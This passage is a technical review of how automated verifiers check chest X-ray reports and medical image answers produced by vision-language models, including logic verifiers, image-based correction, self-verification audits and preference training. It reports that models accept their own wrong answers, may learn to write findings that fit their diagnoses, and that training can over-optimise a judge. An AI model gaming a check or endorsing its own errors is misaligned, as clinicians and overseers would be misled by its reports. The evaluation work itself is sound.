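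An increase in soundness is close to automatic here. Deleting claims can only reduce the number of false ones, and $N$ doesn't change, so even a filter that deleted diagnoses at random would raise $1 - U/N$. The labelled results fit the same formulas as the audit table, which makes it possible to work backwards to approximate figures per claim. For MedGemma-27B they are:

| Labels | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
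|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 30% | 30% | 14% | 8% |
| NIH | 40% | 57% | 39% | 35% |

The filter worked on the NIH films. Of every 100 diagnoses the model wrote, about 40 matched the labels and 60 didn't. The filter deleted roughly 4 of the 40 and 33 of the 60. On CheXpert, it deleted about 40% of both the correct and the wrong diagnoses, so it did no better than deleting diagnoses at random.

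It is unclear from the published numbers why the collections differ. In general, such a filter helps only if a model's findings are more reliable than its diagnoses. The filter removes a correct diagnosis when the model doesn't describe the sign that supports it, and keeps a false one when the model fits its description to the diagnosis, as in the nail-polish case.

Even before filtering, the contrast with the audit is striking: 79% of MedGemma-27B's diagnoses followed from its findings, but only 30–40% matched the labels.

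### What a verdict depends on

*Unmentioned findings count as absent.* With rules as simple as the four above, this does not change what the findings entail, because Z3 can set an unmentioned finding to false anyway. It matters once a rule contains a negation, such as "an opacity without loss of lung volume means consolidation". Under that rule, a report that mentions an opacity but not lung volume entails consolidation, even though the lung may have lost volume. If the right diagnosis was atelectasis, a partial collapse that reduces volume, the verifier rejects it and also lists consolidation as missed.

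Silence often does mean absence in radiology. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating reports, notes that radiologists frequently leave negative findings unstated. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* measured how safe the inference is by having two radiologists re-read CheXpert films:

| Finding | Seen on re-reading but absent from the original report | Present although the original report didn't mention it |
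|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11%) | 16 of 81 (20%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38%) | 21 of 213 (10%) |
| Cardiomegaly | 14 of 32 (44%) | 14 of 195 (7%) |

The right-hand column shows that treating an unmentioned finding as absent would have been wrong in 7–20% of these cases. That probably overstates the problem, since a finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it at least probable. But people wrote these reports, and a model trained on such reports may have learned to omit the same findings.

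*The translation into logic must be correct.* Radiologists write "possible small effusion" and "cannot exclude pneumonia", which are hard to translate into statements that must be true or false. A translator can also correct a mistake without anyone noticing. The best figures on this come from mathematics. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proof steps into a formal language, experts judged the handling unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Most of these failures arose in the translation, and a common cause was that the system quietly fixed a small slip, such as a forgotten matrix transpose. The rates won't carry over to radiology reports, which are a different kind of text, but it is still worrying that the handling was less faithful for incorrect steps, because a verifier is meant to catch errors.

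The check depends on the rules being complete and correct. If no rule leads to a diagnosis, the check marks every claim of it as unsupported and never flags its omission. A rule that is too broad causes the opposite errors. For example, if a rule infers an effusion from every blunted angle, the check accepts reports that claim an effusion and flags reports that omit it, even when an old scar caused the blunting. Some diagnoses, such as pneumonia when it depends on a fever, have no adequate rule of this form.

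*RadHiera* avoids writing rules. Its reward is 1 if every positive label in the impression also occurs among the labels of the findings, and 0 otherwise. This is simple to apply, but the findings must name the disease or use words that the labeller treats as equivalent. A radiologist's report that describes a sign in the findings and draws the inference in the impression could therefore score 0. A model trained on either check could learn to write whatever findings would support its diagnosis.

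The verifier assumes that the findings and the rules don't contradict each other. Suppose a draft contains both "the lungs are clear" and "there is consolidation at the right base", and one rule is that clear lungs contain no consolidation. The findings and rules then can't all be true, with or without a diagnosis added. Z3 therefore finds no valid combination for any $d$, and the verifier marks every diagnosis in the impression as supported, even a pneumothorax with no basis in the report. A consistency check should stop such a draft, and one extra call to the solver, testing $F \land K$ alone, would catch it, but Singh and colleagues don't describe one.

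*The findings are true of the image.* The check depends on this assumption, and better rules or translation cannot remove that dependence. Removing it requires a second reader of the image.

### Correcting a report against the film

Guo, Ansari and Youssef (2026), in *CheXPoT*, use an ordinary image classifier as that second reader. Their system works on a finished report from any generator, in four steps:

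1. RadGraph breaks up the report, and a small language model turns the pieces into checkable claims, such as "a pleural effusion exists" or "the chest tube is on the right".
2. A classifier (a DenseNet-121 network that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on Stanford's CheXpert Plus collection) marks each of 14 labels as present or absent on the film. A technique called Grad-CAM adds, for each label, the point of the image that most influenced the classifier.
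3. A larger language model writes a short program that looks up each claim in this table. It knows the table's layout but not its contents, so it can't bend the program towards a particular answer. The system discards claims that the table can't settle.
4. The small language model rewrites the report to agree with the answers.

Checking each of the 4,145 reports took about nine seconds and cost less than one US cent. For reports by MedGemma-4B, pooled precision over the 14 labels rose from 19.2% to 46.8%, and F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) rose from 23.0% to 49.4%. The gains for MAIRA-2, a specialised report generator, were nearly as large. LLaVA-Med's precision rose from 4.5% to 17.7%.

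Recall rose too, from 28.5% to 52.4% for MedGemma-4B. This is odd for a method that mainly removes claims. The explanation is that one of the 14 labels is "no finding". When the system strips a false effusion from the report of a normal film, the labeller marks the report "no finding" and counts a correct positive. This label accounts for 3,210 of the 5,852 positives in the test set, and its recall rose from 14.5% to 67.2%. Recalculating from the published results for each label separates the effects:

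| Labels counted (MedGemma-4B) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 19% → 47% | 29% → 52% | 23% → 49% |
| Without "no finding" | 15% → 22% | 46% → 34% | 22% → 27% |
| Also without "support devices" (tubes, wires, pacemakers) | 12% → 25% | 33% → 21% | 18% → 23% |

For the 12 actual abnormalities, shown in the bottom row, the correction removed about 3,300 of 4,600 false claims, but also about 230 of 660 true ones. It does distinguish true claims from false ones, but this result is much more modest than the headline. It is also easy to score well on the headline measure. A program that wrote "no finding" for every film without looking at any would get a precision of 77%, a recall of 55% and an F1 of 64% on this test set.

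It also matters which true claims the correction removes. MedGemma-4B's original reports correctly mentioned 32 of the 101 pneumothoraces, and the corrected ones mentioned 15. Correct mentions of pleural effusion fell from 196 to 99 out of 444. Guo and colleagues accurately state that no label's precision or F1 fell significantly for MedGemma-4B, but they omit recall. For LLaVA-Med, they do report significant losses of recall on pneumonia, atelectasis, pneumothorax and effusion. A large pneumothorax can kill within hours, so deleting a correct mention of one can do more harm than a false alarm.

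Guo and colleagues' published example run gives some idea of how coarse the evidence is. The draft mentioned a surgical device, a right-sided chest tube, a pleural effusion and underlying lung disease. The classifier found no support devices, so the program answered that the surgical device didn't exist. It gave no answer about the chest tube, which is also a support device, because "chest tube" isn't one of the 14 labels. It confirmed "underlying lung disease" because the classifier had flagged a lesion, consolidation and atelectasis. It didn't answer questions about position, and the location data could hardly have helped because eight of the 14 labels shared the same Grad-CAM point.

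Guo and colleagues argue that the 14 labels are enough. In all 4,145 drafts, the only conditions they found outside those labels were chronic lung disease, mentioned 48 times, and scoliosis, mentioned 8 times. This count covers only the names of diseases, so side, size and severity remain unchecked.

The scoring is also circular. CheXbert extracted the classifier's training labels from radiologists' findings sections, and the test also treats CheXbert's labels as the truth. If CheXbert consistently misreads a phrase, the classifier can learn the misreading and be scored as correct for repeating it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that no radiologist reviewed the corrected reports.

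In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists judged 970 generated reports for 97 examinations against the images. They considered a report admissible if its clinically relevant content was correct. Agreement with the reference report on positive CheXbert labels did not correlate positively with these judgements (rank correlation −0.13, 95% interval −0.34 to 0.09). GREEN scores correlated much more strongly, at 0.70. The radiologists also found 30 of the 97 original reports inadmissible, so the reference reports are not fully reliable either.

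Given the study's results, a rise in CheXbert precision is poor evidence that CheXPoT's corrections are useful to a radiologist. The study doesn't prove that the corrections are worthless, because the 97 examinations were only those the radiologists had time to finish, and all the reports came from one model.

### Requiring several kinds of evidence to agree

Context-aligned reasoning, a framework from April 2026, moves the check to just before the model states its conclusion. It gives the VLM extra evidence without changing its weights: numerical measurements of image texture and shape, statistics from heat maps of the regions that influenced a classifier, and terms from a medical vocabulary. The model has to reconcile these before it writes an impression, and it must list its evidence, uncertainty and limitations with the impression.

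The average number of hallucinated keywords per output fell from 1.14 with the image alone to 0.25. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the system separates abnormal from normal films, rose slightly from 0.918 to 0.925.

Most of the fall in hallucinated keywords came from adding the text of the radiology report. Image measurements and heat maps together lowered the count only to 0.60, and adding the report lowered it to 0.25. A system that drafts reports for unread films won't have an existing report to draw on. Copying from a report would also lower the count without any better reading of the image.

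Agreement is also weaker evidence when the sources aren't independent. A heat map computed from the same film shows which regions a classifier relied on, and it will match the classifier's output even when that output is wrong. The model's stated uncertainty also doesn't change much with new evidence. Over 50 sampled studies, it went from 0.70 to 0.68 when the model received the extra measurements, and on CheXpert films it often stayed at exactly 0.70.

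### Flagging a claim or withholding an answer

Deleting a doubtful sentence hides the doubt from the reader. The alternative is to keep the sentence and mark it as uncertain. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence in whole reports and in single sentences. Training cut the average gap between stated confidence and correctness by over 80%. When the researchers removed sentences below a confidence threshold, the precision of the rest rose steadily with the threshold, but the reports became less complete. They recommend sending low-confidence sentences to a person for review instead of removing them automatically. That seems right given the pneumothoraces lost with CheXPoT.

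A flag can also have more than two levels. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, compares each sentence of a radiology summary with the findings and assigns it one of three grades. A supported sentence gives a radiologist no information beyond the findings. A partly supported one starts from a real finding but adds a clinically meaningful interpretation, and an unsupported one introduces something new, such as a diagnosis or a cause. This standard is stricter than the logic verifier's, which accepts any interpretation that a rule permits. Under *CARE*'s grades, "effusion" inferred from a blunted angle would be partly supported at best. The middle grade is useful because so much of an impression is interpretation, and a reviewer can judge the step from sign to disease without rereading everything else.

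Some systems decline to answer certain questions. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, put the same question to a model several times, grouped the answers by meaning and discarded questions whose answers varied too much in meaning. GPT-4o, now an old model, answered 76.3% of the remaining questions correctly, but only 334 of 706 remained. With GPT-4.1, 499 questions remained, and it answered 63.8% of them correctly. The method needs no labels, rules or second model, but it misses errors that a model repeats every time. The consistency that Wind and colleagues measured makes this a real risk.

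Conformal prediction offers a set of candidate reports instead of one, and uses past cases to choose the set's size so that at least one candidate is acceptable with a chosen probability, such as 70%. This statistical guarantee applies only to the definition of "acceptable" used in calibration. Kontogeorgis and colleagues calibrated two methods with a CheXbert threshold, then measured how often the sets contained a report that radiologists would accept. One method offered about five reports per film and reached 67–68%, just short of the 70% target. The other reached 75–76%, but its sets held 9.6 to 9.9 of the ten available reports, so it excluded almost none. With a stricter CheXbert threshold, neither method could produce a usable set at that target. Even when the guarantee holds, a radiologist with five drafts still has to read the film to work out which one is right.

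## How often verifiers accept wrong claims

Deleting, flagging and withholding claims all depend on a verifier's verdicts. Accepting a wrong claim is usually worse than rejecting a correct one, which takes up some of a radiologist's time, because the wrong claim then reaches the reader with the verifier's approval. The share of wrong claims that a verifier accepts is its false acceptance rate.

Some evaluations of medical verifiers measure something other than how often they accept wrong claims. *MedGEN-Bench* (2025) compares a medical VLM judge with three clinicians on 1,000 cases, using correlations, average differences and a measure of agreement on a five-point scale. A judge that scored every answer one point too high would correlate with the clinicians as well as one that scored correctly. *Med-RewardBench* (2025) has 1,026 cases in which a judge compares two answers. That is a sensible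 test for a judge used to build preference pairs, but a judge can rank two answers correctly and still accept both when it sees them separately.

Two audits from 2026 directly measure false acceptance, one in verifiers that read a radiologist's report and the other in models that check answers against the image.

### Patient pairs and evidence pairs

*Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* tested 43 verifiers on radiologists' reports from five public collections, four American and one Spanish. Each verifier received the findings section of a report, one or two sentences of cited reference text, and a statement such as "cardiomegaly is absent". It was supposed to accept the statement only if the report agreed with it and the citation supported it.

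They also built BRACE (Building Report And Citation Examples), a framework for training such verifiers. BRACE takes reports from MIMIC-CXR and uses CheXbert to label seven findings in the impressions as present or absent. It adds sentences from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, that two language models both judged to support a statement, plus similar sentences that a third language model wrote.

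Take a Radiopaedia sentence stating that there is no associated cardiomegaly. It supports the statement "cardiomegaly is absent", but the right verdict also depends on the patient:

| Patient's report | Cited sentence | Right verdict on "cardiomegaly is absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal heart size | No associated cardiomegaly | Accept |
| Cardiomegaly | No associated cardiomegaly | Reject |
| Normal heart size | Nothing about the absence of cardiomegaly | Reject |

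The two patients with the same citation form a patient pair. A verifier that ignores the report must give both the same score. The two citations for the patient with the normal heart form an evidence pair, which a verifier that ignores the citation must also score equally. Accuracy on either kind of pair is the share of pairs in which the acceptable case gets the higher score. Ties count as half, so a verifier that ignores the relevant input gets exactly 50%.

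Earlier tests removed or replaced the citation and left the report alone. A verifier that never reads the report can pass them.

### How a baseline scores 0.966 without the report

One of the 43 verifiers was a simple baseline that never received the report, a logistic regression on the words of the statement and the citation. Its AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable example scores above a randomly chosen unacceptable one) was 0.966 on MIMIC-CXR. The five general language models and seven publicly available verifiers all received the report, and all had lower AUROCs.

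The make-up of the test set explains this. Of its 3,247 unacceptable examples, 2,402 (74%) have a citation that doesn't support the statement, and the wording of the citation and statement is enough to recognise them. The other 845 (26%) have a supporting citation but contradict the report. For these, the baseline can play the odds. The test set has 257 cases with cardiomegaly and only 32 without, so a well-cited "cardiomegaly is present" is right in 257 of 289 cases, and a well-cited "cardiomegaly is absent" in only 32 of 289. By the published counts for all seven findings, ranking statements in this way puts an acceptable example above a contradicted one about 87% of the time. The expected AUROC is then

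$$0.74 \times 1 + 0.26 \times 0.87 \approx 0.966$$

which is what the baseline got. Its accuracy on patient pairs was 50%.

### Training on contradictions

Training doesn't teach a verifier to use the patient's report unless some examples require it. The researchers trained six verifiers on sets in which every statement with a supporting citation was also true of the patient, so every label could be determined from the statement and citation alone. BRACE adds contradicted examples, which pair a statement and its supporting citation with a patient for whom the statement is false.

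To compare verifiers fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it accepted 90% of the acceptable examples in the MIMIC-CXR test set. They then applied the verifiers to statements from ReXErr, a collection of MIMIC-CXR reports into which a language model had inserted errors:

| Verifiers | Accuracy on patient pairs | Contradicted statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with BRACE | 90–93% | 23.9% on average (20–31%) |
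| Trained without contradicted examples | 50–59% | 83.0% on average (62–95%) |
| General language models, no extra training | 88–93% | 23–38% |
| Baseline without the report | 50% | 65% |

The second row's acceptance figures cover four of the six verifiers, because the other two could not be set close enough to the 90% threshold. Training without contradicted examples can remove an ability that a model already had. Qwen3-8B, a general language model, got 90.5% of patient pairs right before extra training. It got 50.2% right after training on BRACE without the contradicted examples, and 92.7% after training with them.

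The general language models checked statements against the report about as well as the BRACE verifiers did, but they were much worse at checking the citation. When the report agreed with a statement but the citation didn't support it, they accepted the statement 83.0% of the time on average, although their prompt required both conditions to be met. The BRACE verifiers accepted such statements 16.9% of the time.

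That figure is low partly because four of the eleven BRACE verifiers rejected most statements, even when the report and the citation both supported them. The BRACE verifiers also rejected many supported statements when the citations came from Radiopaedia articles outside the training set. They accepted between 18% and 73% of the statements that agreed with the report, while the general models accepted 79–95%.

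The 23.9% is also too low for real drafts, because it was measured on inserted errors. The researchers ran six report generators on films from another collection and extracted statements about the seven findings. The BRACE verifiers accepted 27–58% of the statements that contradicted the radiologist's report, while verifiers trained without contradicted examples accepted 70–99%.

The BRACE verifiers did best when the statement called a finding absent but the impression plainly reported it, accepting 2–11% of such examples. They accepted 24–73% of examples in which the statement called a finding present but the impression didn't mention it. These examples are labeled "contradicted" because, by convention, an unmentioned finding counts as absent, so some of these acceptances may not be mistakes.

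Two radiologists, both co-authors, checked samples of the labels. On whether a report states a finding, the automatic labels matched one radiologist in 96.4% of cases and the other in 95.7%, while the radiologists agreed with each other in 97.7%. The citation labels are much less reliable. Both radiologists confirmed only 19% of the Radiopaedia sentences in the basic evidence sets, compared with 75% of the machine-written sentences they read. The contrast between verifiers remained when the analysis was limited to support that both radiologists had confirmed. In that analysis, the BRACE verifiers accepted at most 39% of statements that agreed with the report but were not supported by the citation, and the general models accepted 59–90%.

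These verifiers judged single statements well but did not grade whole reports well. The researchers compared the share of a report's statements that each BRACE verifier rejected with radiologists' counts of significant errors. On 68 reports from one collection, none of the eleven verifiers showed a significant correlation, whereas GREEN did on a larger set from the same collection. This isn't surprising, because the BRACE verifiers judge only whether seven findings are present or absent and cannot detect errors of side, size or severity.

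### Models that check their own answers

All the BRACE verifiers need a radiologist's report. When no radiologist has read the film, an easy alternative is to have the model that gave the answer re-examine the image. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) audited this practice with a framework called VeriMap.

The study used six small open models, including MedGemma 1.5, and five sets of medical image questions covering radiology, pathology and other fields. Each model first answered a question. In a fresh conversation, the same model then received the image, the question and the proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. A separate language model had already labelled each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the dataset's reference answer, and an expert agreed with 98 of 100 sampled labels.

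The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Their balanced accuracy averaged 55%, compared with 50% for chance. These figures imply that they accepted about 81% of their right answers, so wrong answers were only slightly less likely to be accepted than right ones. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, the share of wrong answers accepted was higher than the share of right answers rejected.

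Jin and colleagues tested one of the six, Phi-4-Multimodal, on 255 questions for which it had accepted one answer and had also produced a different one. When they asked it to judge the two answers separately, it accepted both for 187 questions. Where the two answers were "yes" and "no", it accepted both for 63 of 68 questions.

In a smaller comparison of five models, the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on everyday ones. The audit included no frontier commercial models, so the 71% is not an estimate for them.

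### Errors that the model and its verifier share

A model with a high false acceptance rate could be accepting nearly every answer. To test whether models are especially likely to accept their own mistakes, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without revealing which model had written each answer, for a total of 122,364 judgements. Their statistical model accounted for differences in how often each verifier accepts answers overall and how often each model's errors are accepted by all verifiers.

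Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors. The odds of acceptance ranged from 2.32 times as high (Lingshu-7B) to 8.53 times as high (MedGemma 1.5). For example, a verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 90% at 8.53.

Part of this is that models generally prefer their own answers, right or wrong. In a smaller experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, models accepted their own right answers 10.5 percentage points more often than those of other models, after adjustment. For wrong answers, the gap was 17.6 points. The additional gap of about 7 points (95% interval 2 to 12) is specific to errors. It varied by model and was 26 points for Gemma-4 but −7 for Phi-4. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, which could be a shared blind spot, a familiar style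 of answer or something else.

Using a different model as the verifier should help, but different models can make the same mistakes. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. The paper's method looks for contradictions that models share, which give a minimum for the shared error without any labels. It misses shared errors that are internally consistent, because they leave no contradiction to find. For example, if several models mistake a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung and describe it consistently, their agreement looks like confirmation.

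### Why a second look is not enough

The verifier may be accepting wrong claims because it isn't using the image or because the proposed answer is biasing its output. Jin and colleagues tested both explanations.

To test whether the verdicts depended on the image, they replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same question set, matching the type of question where possible. The swap overturned 26% of the acceptances of wrong answers (271 of 1,055) and 20% of the acceptances of right answers (248 of 1,218). No verdict should have changed if the image had played no part, so the verdicts did depend on it, but this did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Acceptances that survived the swap don't prove that a model ignored the image, because the most similar image may show the same finding.

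In a more direct test, the researchers used existing expert-drawn boxes to show the models where to look, either by marking the relevant region or by cropping the image to it. Across 194 model-question pairs, marking lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of right answers by 6.4. Cropping lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 13.7 points and of right answers by 23.8. Neither method reliably improved the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, though with only 42 distinct images the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

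The model solved each question again with the proposed answer hidden, so that the answer could not influence it. Of 1,503 wrong answers, only 125 (8%) became right. In 76% of cases the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it, and in the remaining 16% it was wrong in another way or unresolved.

The skin fold shows why neither remedy is sufficient. Suppose a model mistakes the fold for a pneumothorax. When it checks its answer against the correct film, it detects the same line and accepts it. This verdict depends on the image, since erasing the fold would probably change it. Hiding the answer doesn't help, because the model would detect the line again and make the same diagnosis. The check needs an observation that would differ if the answer were wrong, such as whether lung markings continue beyond the line.

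Models of this size often answer incorrectly even when given the fact that settles the question. The researchers asked five of them whether a marked structure lay left or right of an image's midpoint, or above or below it. The models returned the correct verdict in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when they received the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when they received a true but irrelevant coordinate. The relevant fact therefore helped more than extra information in general.

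### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues turned this into a procedure called MirageCheck, which re-examines the answers a model has accepted. The same model performs every step, in separate conversations that each contain only part of the information.

Suppose the question is which side a pleural effusion is on, and the model has answered "right" and accepted its answer. The film actually shows the effusion on the left. MirageCheck first has the model answer again without seeing its earlier answer, and this time it says "left". Three steps follow:

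1. *Contrast.* The model sees both answers but not the film, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them: "Is the blunted costophrenic angle on the side with the L marker or on the opposite side?"
2. *Measure.* In a new conversation, the model sees the film and this question but neither answer. It reports that the angle on the side with the L marker is blunted.
3. *Bind.* The model sees that observation and the two answers in random order, without the film and without knowing which answer came first. It chooses "left". This isn't the original answer, so MirageCheck withdraws the acceptance.

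The second answer does not count as a vote, so "right" would have stood even if the model had reported a blunted angle on the side opposite the marker. MirageCheck can still fail if the model misreads the film in the second step. It also never rechecks an answer that the ordinary check rejected.

False acceptance fell on every question set, and balanced accuracy rose on four of the five:

| Question set | Wrong answers accepted, ordinary check | With MirageCheck | Balanced accuracy, ordinary check | With MirageCheck |
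|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 73.8% | 32.4% | 53.5% | 62.1% |
| VQA-RAD | 73.6% | 42.3% | 55.4% | 63.7% |
| SLAKE | 68.2% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 63.5% |
| PMC-VQA | 72.9% | 36.0% | 57.0% | 65.3% |
| MedXpert-QA | 76.1% | 42.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |

The strongest competitor was self-grounded verification, in which the model describes the image before it sees the answer it has to judge. MirageCheck beats it, but the margin is slightly uncertain because the published averages differ. Averaged over the question sets, MirageCheck accepts 39.5% of wrong answers and has a balanced accuracy of 61.2%. The results for each model cover the same 30 combinations but average to 44.8% and 59.8%. On these less favourable per-model figures, MirageCheck's false acceptance is 14.6 points lower than that of self-grounded verification, and its balanced accuracy is 2.6 points higher. It also rejects about 36% of right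 answers, compared with 19% for the ordinary check.

On MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, the published rates imply that MirageCheck cut acceptance of wrong answers from 76% to 42%, but also cut acceptance of right answers from about 80% to 46%. Withdrawing acceptances at random would have had nearly the same effect. A plausible reason is that such questions often depend on medical reasoning, not on one visible feature. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that MirageCheck doesn't address questions that depend mainly on clinical history or laboratory results.

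On PMC-VQA, by contrast, MirageCheck clearly beat random withdrawal, with a balanced accuracy of 64.2% against 55.3%. Both were supposed to withdraw the same number of acceptances, but judging by the published error rates, the random control withdrew far fewer. Matching the numbers wouldn't help the control, since more random withdrawals would only pull its balanced accuracy towards 50%. A simpler rule, which withdrew an acceptance whenever the model's second answer differed from its first, reached 58.2%.

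All three steps reduce how often the procedure accepts wrong answers. On a subset of PathVQA, the full procedure accepted 53.0% of wrong answers and had a balanced accuracy of 58.3%. Without Contrast, it accepted 72.4% and had a balanced accuracy of 53.5%. Without Measure, the figures were 68.8% and 54.6%. Removing Bind also raised false acceptance to 68.8%, but its effect on balanced accuracy is uncertain because the paper gives both 54.6% and 45.4%. Hiding information from the model mattered less than the steps themselves. Letting the model see both answers during Measure raised false acceptance by 3.0 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.6). Revealing the original answer during Bind raised it by 1.1 points, which could be chance.

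MirageCheck makes about nine model calls per question on the two datasets where the researchers counted them, so they compared it with a majority vote over nine ordinary checks on MedXpert-QA and PMC-VQA. MirageCheck accepted 55.8% of wrong answers, compared with 76.0% for the vote. It also rejected more right answers (24.8% compared with 10.8%), so its balanced accuracy was only about 3 points higher. The comparison covers only the 1,103 of 2,400 cases in which every method tested returned a usable verdict.

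### When the verdict becomes feedback

A wrong verdict does more damage if the model acts on it. Jin and colleagues had a model answer a question, check the answer, and then answer again after receiving the verdict and explanation, for up to five turns. They ran 6,000 of these sequences with the ordinary check and 6,000 with MirageCheck, starting from the same answers.

| | Ordinary check | MirageCheck |
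|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the start | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| Accuracy at the end | 38.6% | 41.3% |
| Wrong starting answers followed by at least one false acceptance | 87.7% | 42.7% |

Five rounds of ordinary self-checking made the answers slightly worse. Depending on the question set, 67–96% of the answers that started wrong were still wrong at the end and were accepted, while only 1.5–5.9% ended right. The wording of the feedback may partly explain the loss of right answers, because the prompt for the next attempt asks the model to provide "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict.

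MirageCheck prevented the decline but produced no real improvement. About half of its average advantage comes from one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, mostly because that model's accuracy on VQA-RAD ended at 59.5% with MirageCheck and 34.0% without it. For MedGemma 1.5, the model that most often accepted its own errors, MirageCheck increased false acceptance on three of the five question sets.

The fall from 87.7% to 42.7% is less certain than the accuracy figures. Phi-4 accepted about 38% of wrong answers in single checks with MirageCheck, but in the loop only about 2% of its wrong starting answers ever received a false acceptance. Several rounds of the same check should produce at least as many false acceptances as one round, so the two setups must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the number of unusable outputs.

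### What a verifier audit should report

A false acceptance rate means little without the acceptance rate for correct claims. A verifier that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but a balanced accuracy of 50%. BRACE addresses this by fixing the acceptance rate for correct examples at 90%, while Jin and colleagues report balanced accuracy. Either method works if the audit also measures how many correct claims the verifier accepts under new conditions, where several BRACE verifiers did badly.

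Readers also need to know how often the model is right before any check. At the average rates from VeriMap, the ordinary check accepts 81% of right answers and 71% of wrong ones. If a model is right 41% of the time, about 45% of the answers accepted by that check would be right, compared with about 50% for MirageCheck. An "accepted" label from either check should barely change a radiologist's opinion of an answer.

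An audit should test whether a verifier uses each input by changing only that input, in a way that reverses the correct verdict. Patient pairs do this for the report, and evidence pairs do it for the citation. Swapping in a similar image may not reverse the verdict, because the new image may show the same finding. Erasing the lesion, as Gurram and colleagues did, is closer to a suitable test for an image verifier, provided that someone checks the edited images for leftover traces.

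Finally, the test should include wrong claims from the model the verifier will check, with a separate false acceptance rate for them. If MedGemma 1.5 checks its own claims, a rate measured on other models' errors would be far too low. The same applies to a verifier built from a related model or trained on similar data. The separate rate matters even more if the verdicts will later be used as training labels. For a check such as Singh and colleagues' logic verifier, the test must also include diagnoses that follow logically from false findings.

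## Training on outputs ranked by an automatic verifier

A verifier that accepts 71% of wrong answers is poor at filtering outputs, but it may still be good enough for training, where it only has to rank one output above another. Random ranking errors largely cancel out over thousands of training pairs. Systematic errors, such as a bias towards longer reports, don't cancel out, and DPO can amplify them.

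### Sample, score, pair, train

In the common procedure, a model that has already learned from radiologists' reports writes several reports for the same film, a verifier scores them, and DPO trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring report to the lowest-scoring one. The reports differ because the model picks words at random according to their probabilities. Since the model wrote both reports, training addresses mistakes it actually makes. But if every sampled report misses a finding, such as an effusion, the pair can't teach the model to report it. Using the highest and lowest scores also brings the verifier's mistakes into training, because the top-scoring report is often one that the verifier scored too high.

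### Two judges and five objectives

*CheXalign*, which Hein and colleagues released in 2024 and later revised, is the clearest early example. They sampled reports from CheXagent, a VLM with 8 billion parameters, and from the newer, smaller CheXagent-2, for which they used the full MIMIC-CXR training set of about 148,000 examples. The two judges were GREEN, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and BERTScore, a general measure that needs little compute and compares the words of two texts using vectors from a small language model with no medical training.

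The samples differed enough to rank. CheXagent's preferred reports had an average GREEN score of 0.63, against 0.26 for the rejected ones, and ties removed only 1.6% of the films. The preferred reports also scored higher on CheXbert, which neither judge uses, with an average F1 of about 0.65 against about 0.46 for the rejected ones, whichever judge ranked them.

Hein and colleagues then trained CheXagent with DPO and four alternatives:

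- *Length-controlled DPO* adds a term for the difference in length, so a pair teaches the model less when the preferred report is the longer one.
- *IPO* (identity preference optimisation) pushes the gap between the two log-probability changes towards a fixed target. In DPO, a wider gap always lowers the loss.
- *KTO* (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) doesn't need pairs. It treats each report separately as desirable or undesirable.
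- *ORPO* (odds-ratio preference optimisation) drops the frozen copy of the model. It combines ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred report with a penalty that lowers the odds of the rejected one.

The table shows the average of four CheXbert F1 scores on the MIMIC-CXR test set, as a percentage. Each score covers either all 14 labels or a subset of five, and weights either labels or mentions equally.

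| Model and objective | GREEN as judge | BERTScore as judge |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent before preference training | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| DPO | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| Length-controlled DPO | 48.1 | 53.0 |
| IPO | 49.3 | 53.8 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 51.5 | 53.1 |
| CheXagent-2 before preference training | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| DPO | 56.4 | 55.0 |

For CheXagent, BERTScore was a better judge than GREEN under every objective, although it needs less compute. Hein and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that training over-optimised GREEN more than BERTScore. Differences in the quality of the pairs are unlikely to explain the result, since the two judges' choices had similar CheXbert scores.

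Training on pairs ranked by BERTScore lowered CheXagent-2's F1 for pneumonia from 0.284 to 0.066, a drop that is not visible in the average scores, while training on pairs ranked by GREEN raised it to 0.325. Four of the five CheXagent models trained with BERTScore also ended with a lower F1 for pneumonia than before. A plausible explanation is that pneumonia is usually a conclusion, often a single word in a fifty-word report, so a measure of overall similarity falls little when that word is wrong. This explanation is tentative because each result comes from a single training run. Still, the results are a reason not to choose a verifier by its average score when the aim is to reduce unsupported diagnoses.

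CheXbert is only a partly independent test. It didn't rank the pairs or choose the training settings, so it is independent of the two judges' formulas. But all three compare the model's text with the same kind of reference report, so a finding that radiologists habitually leave out will count against the model in both training and testing.

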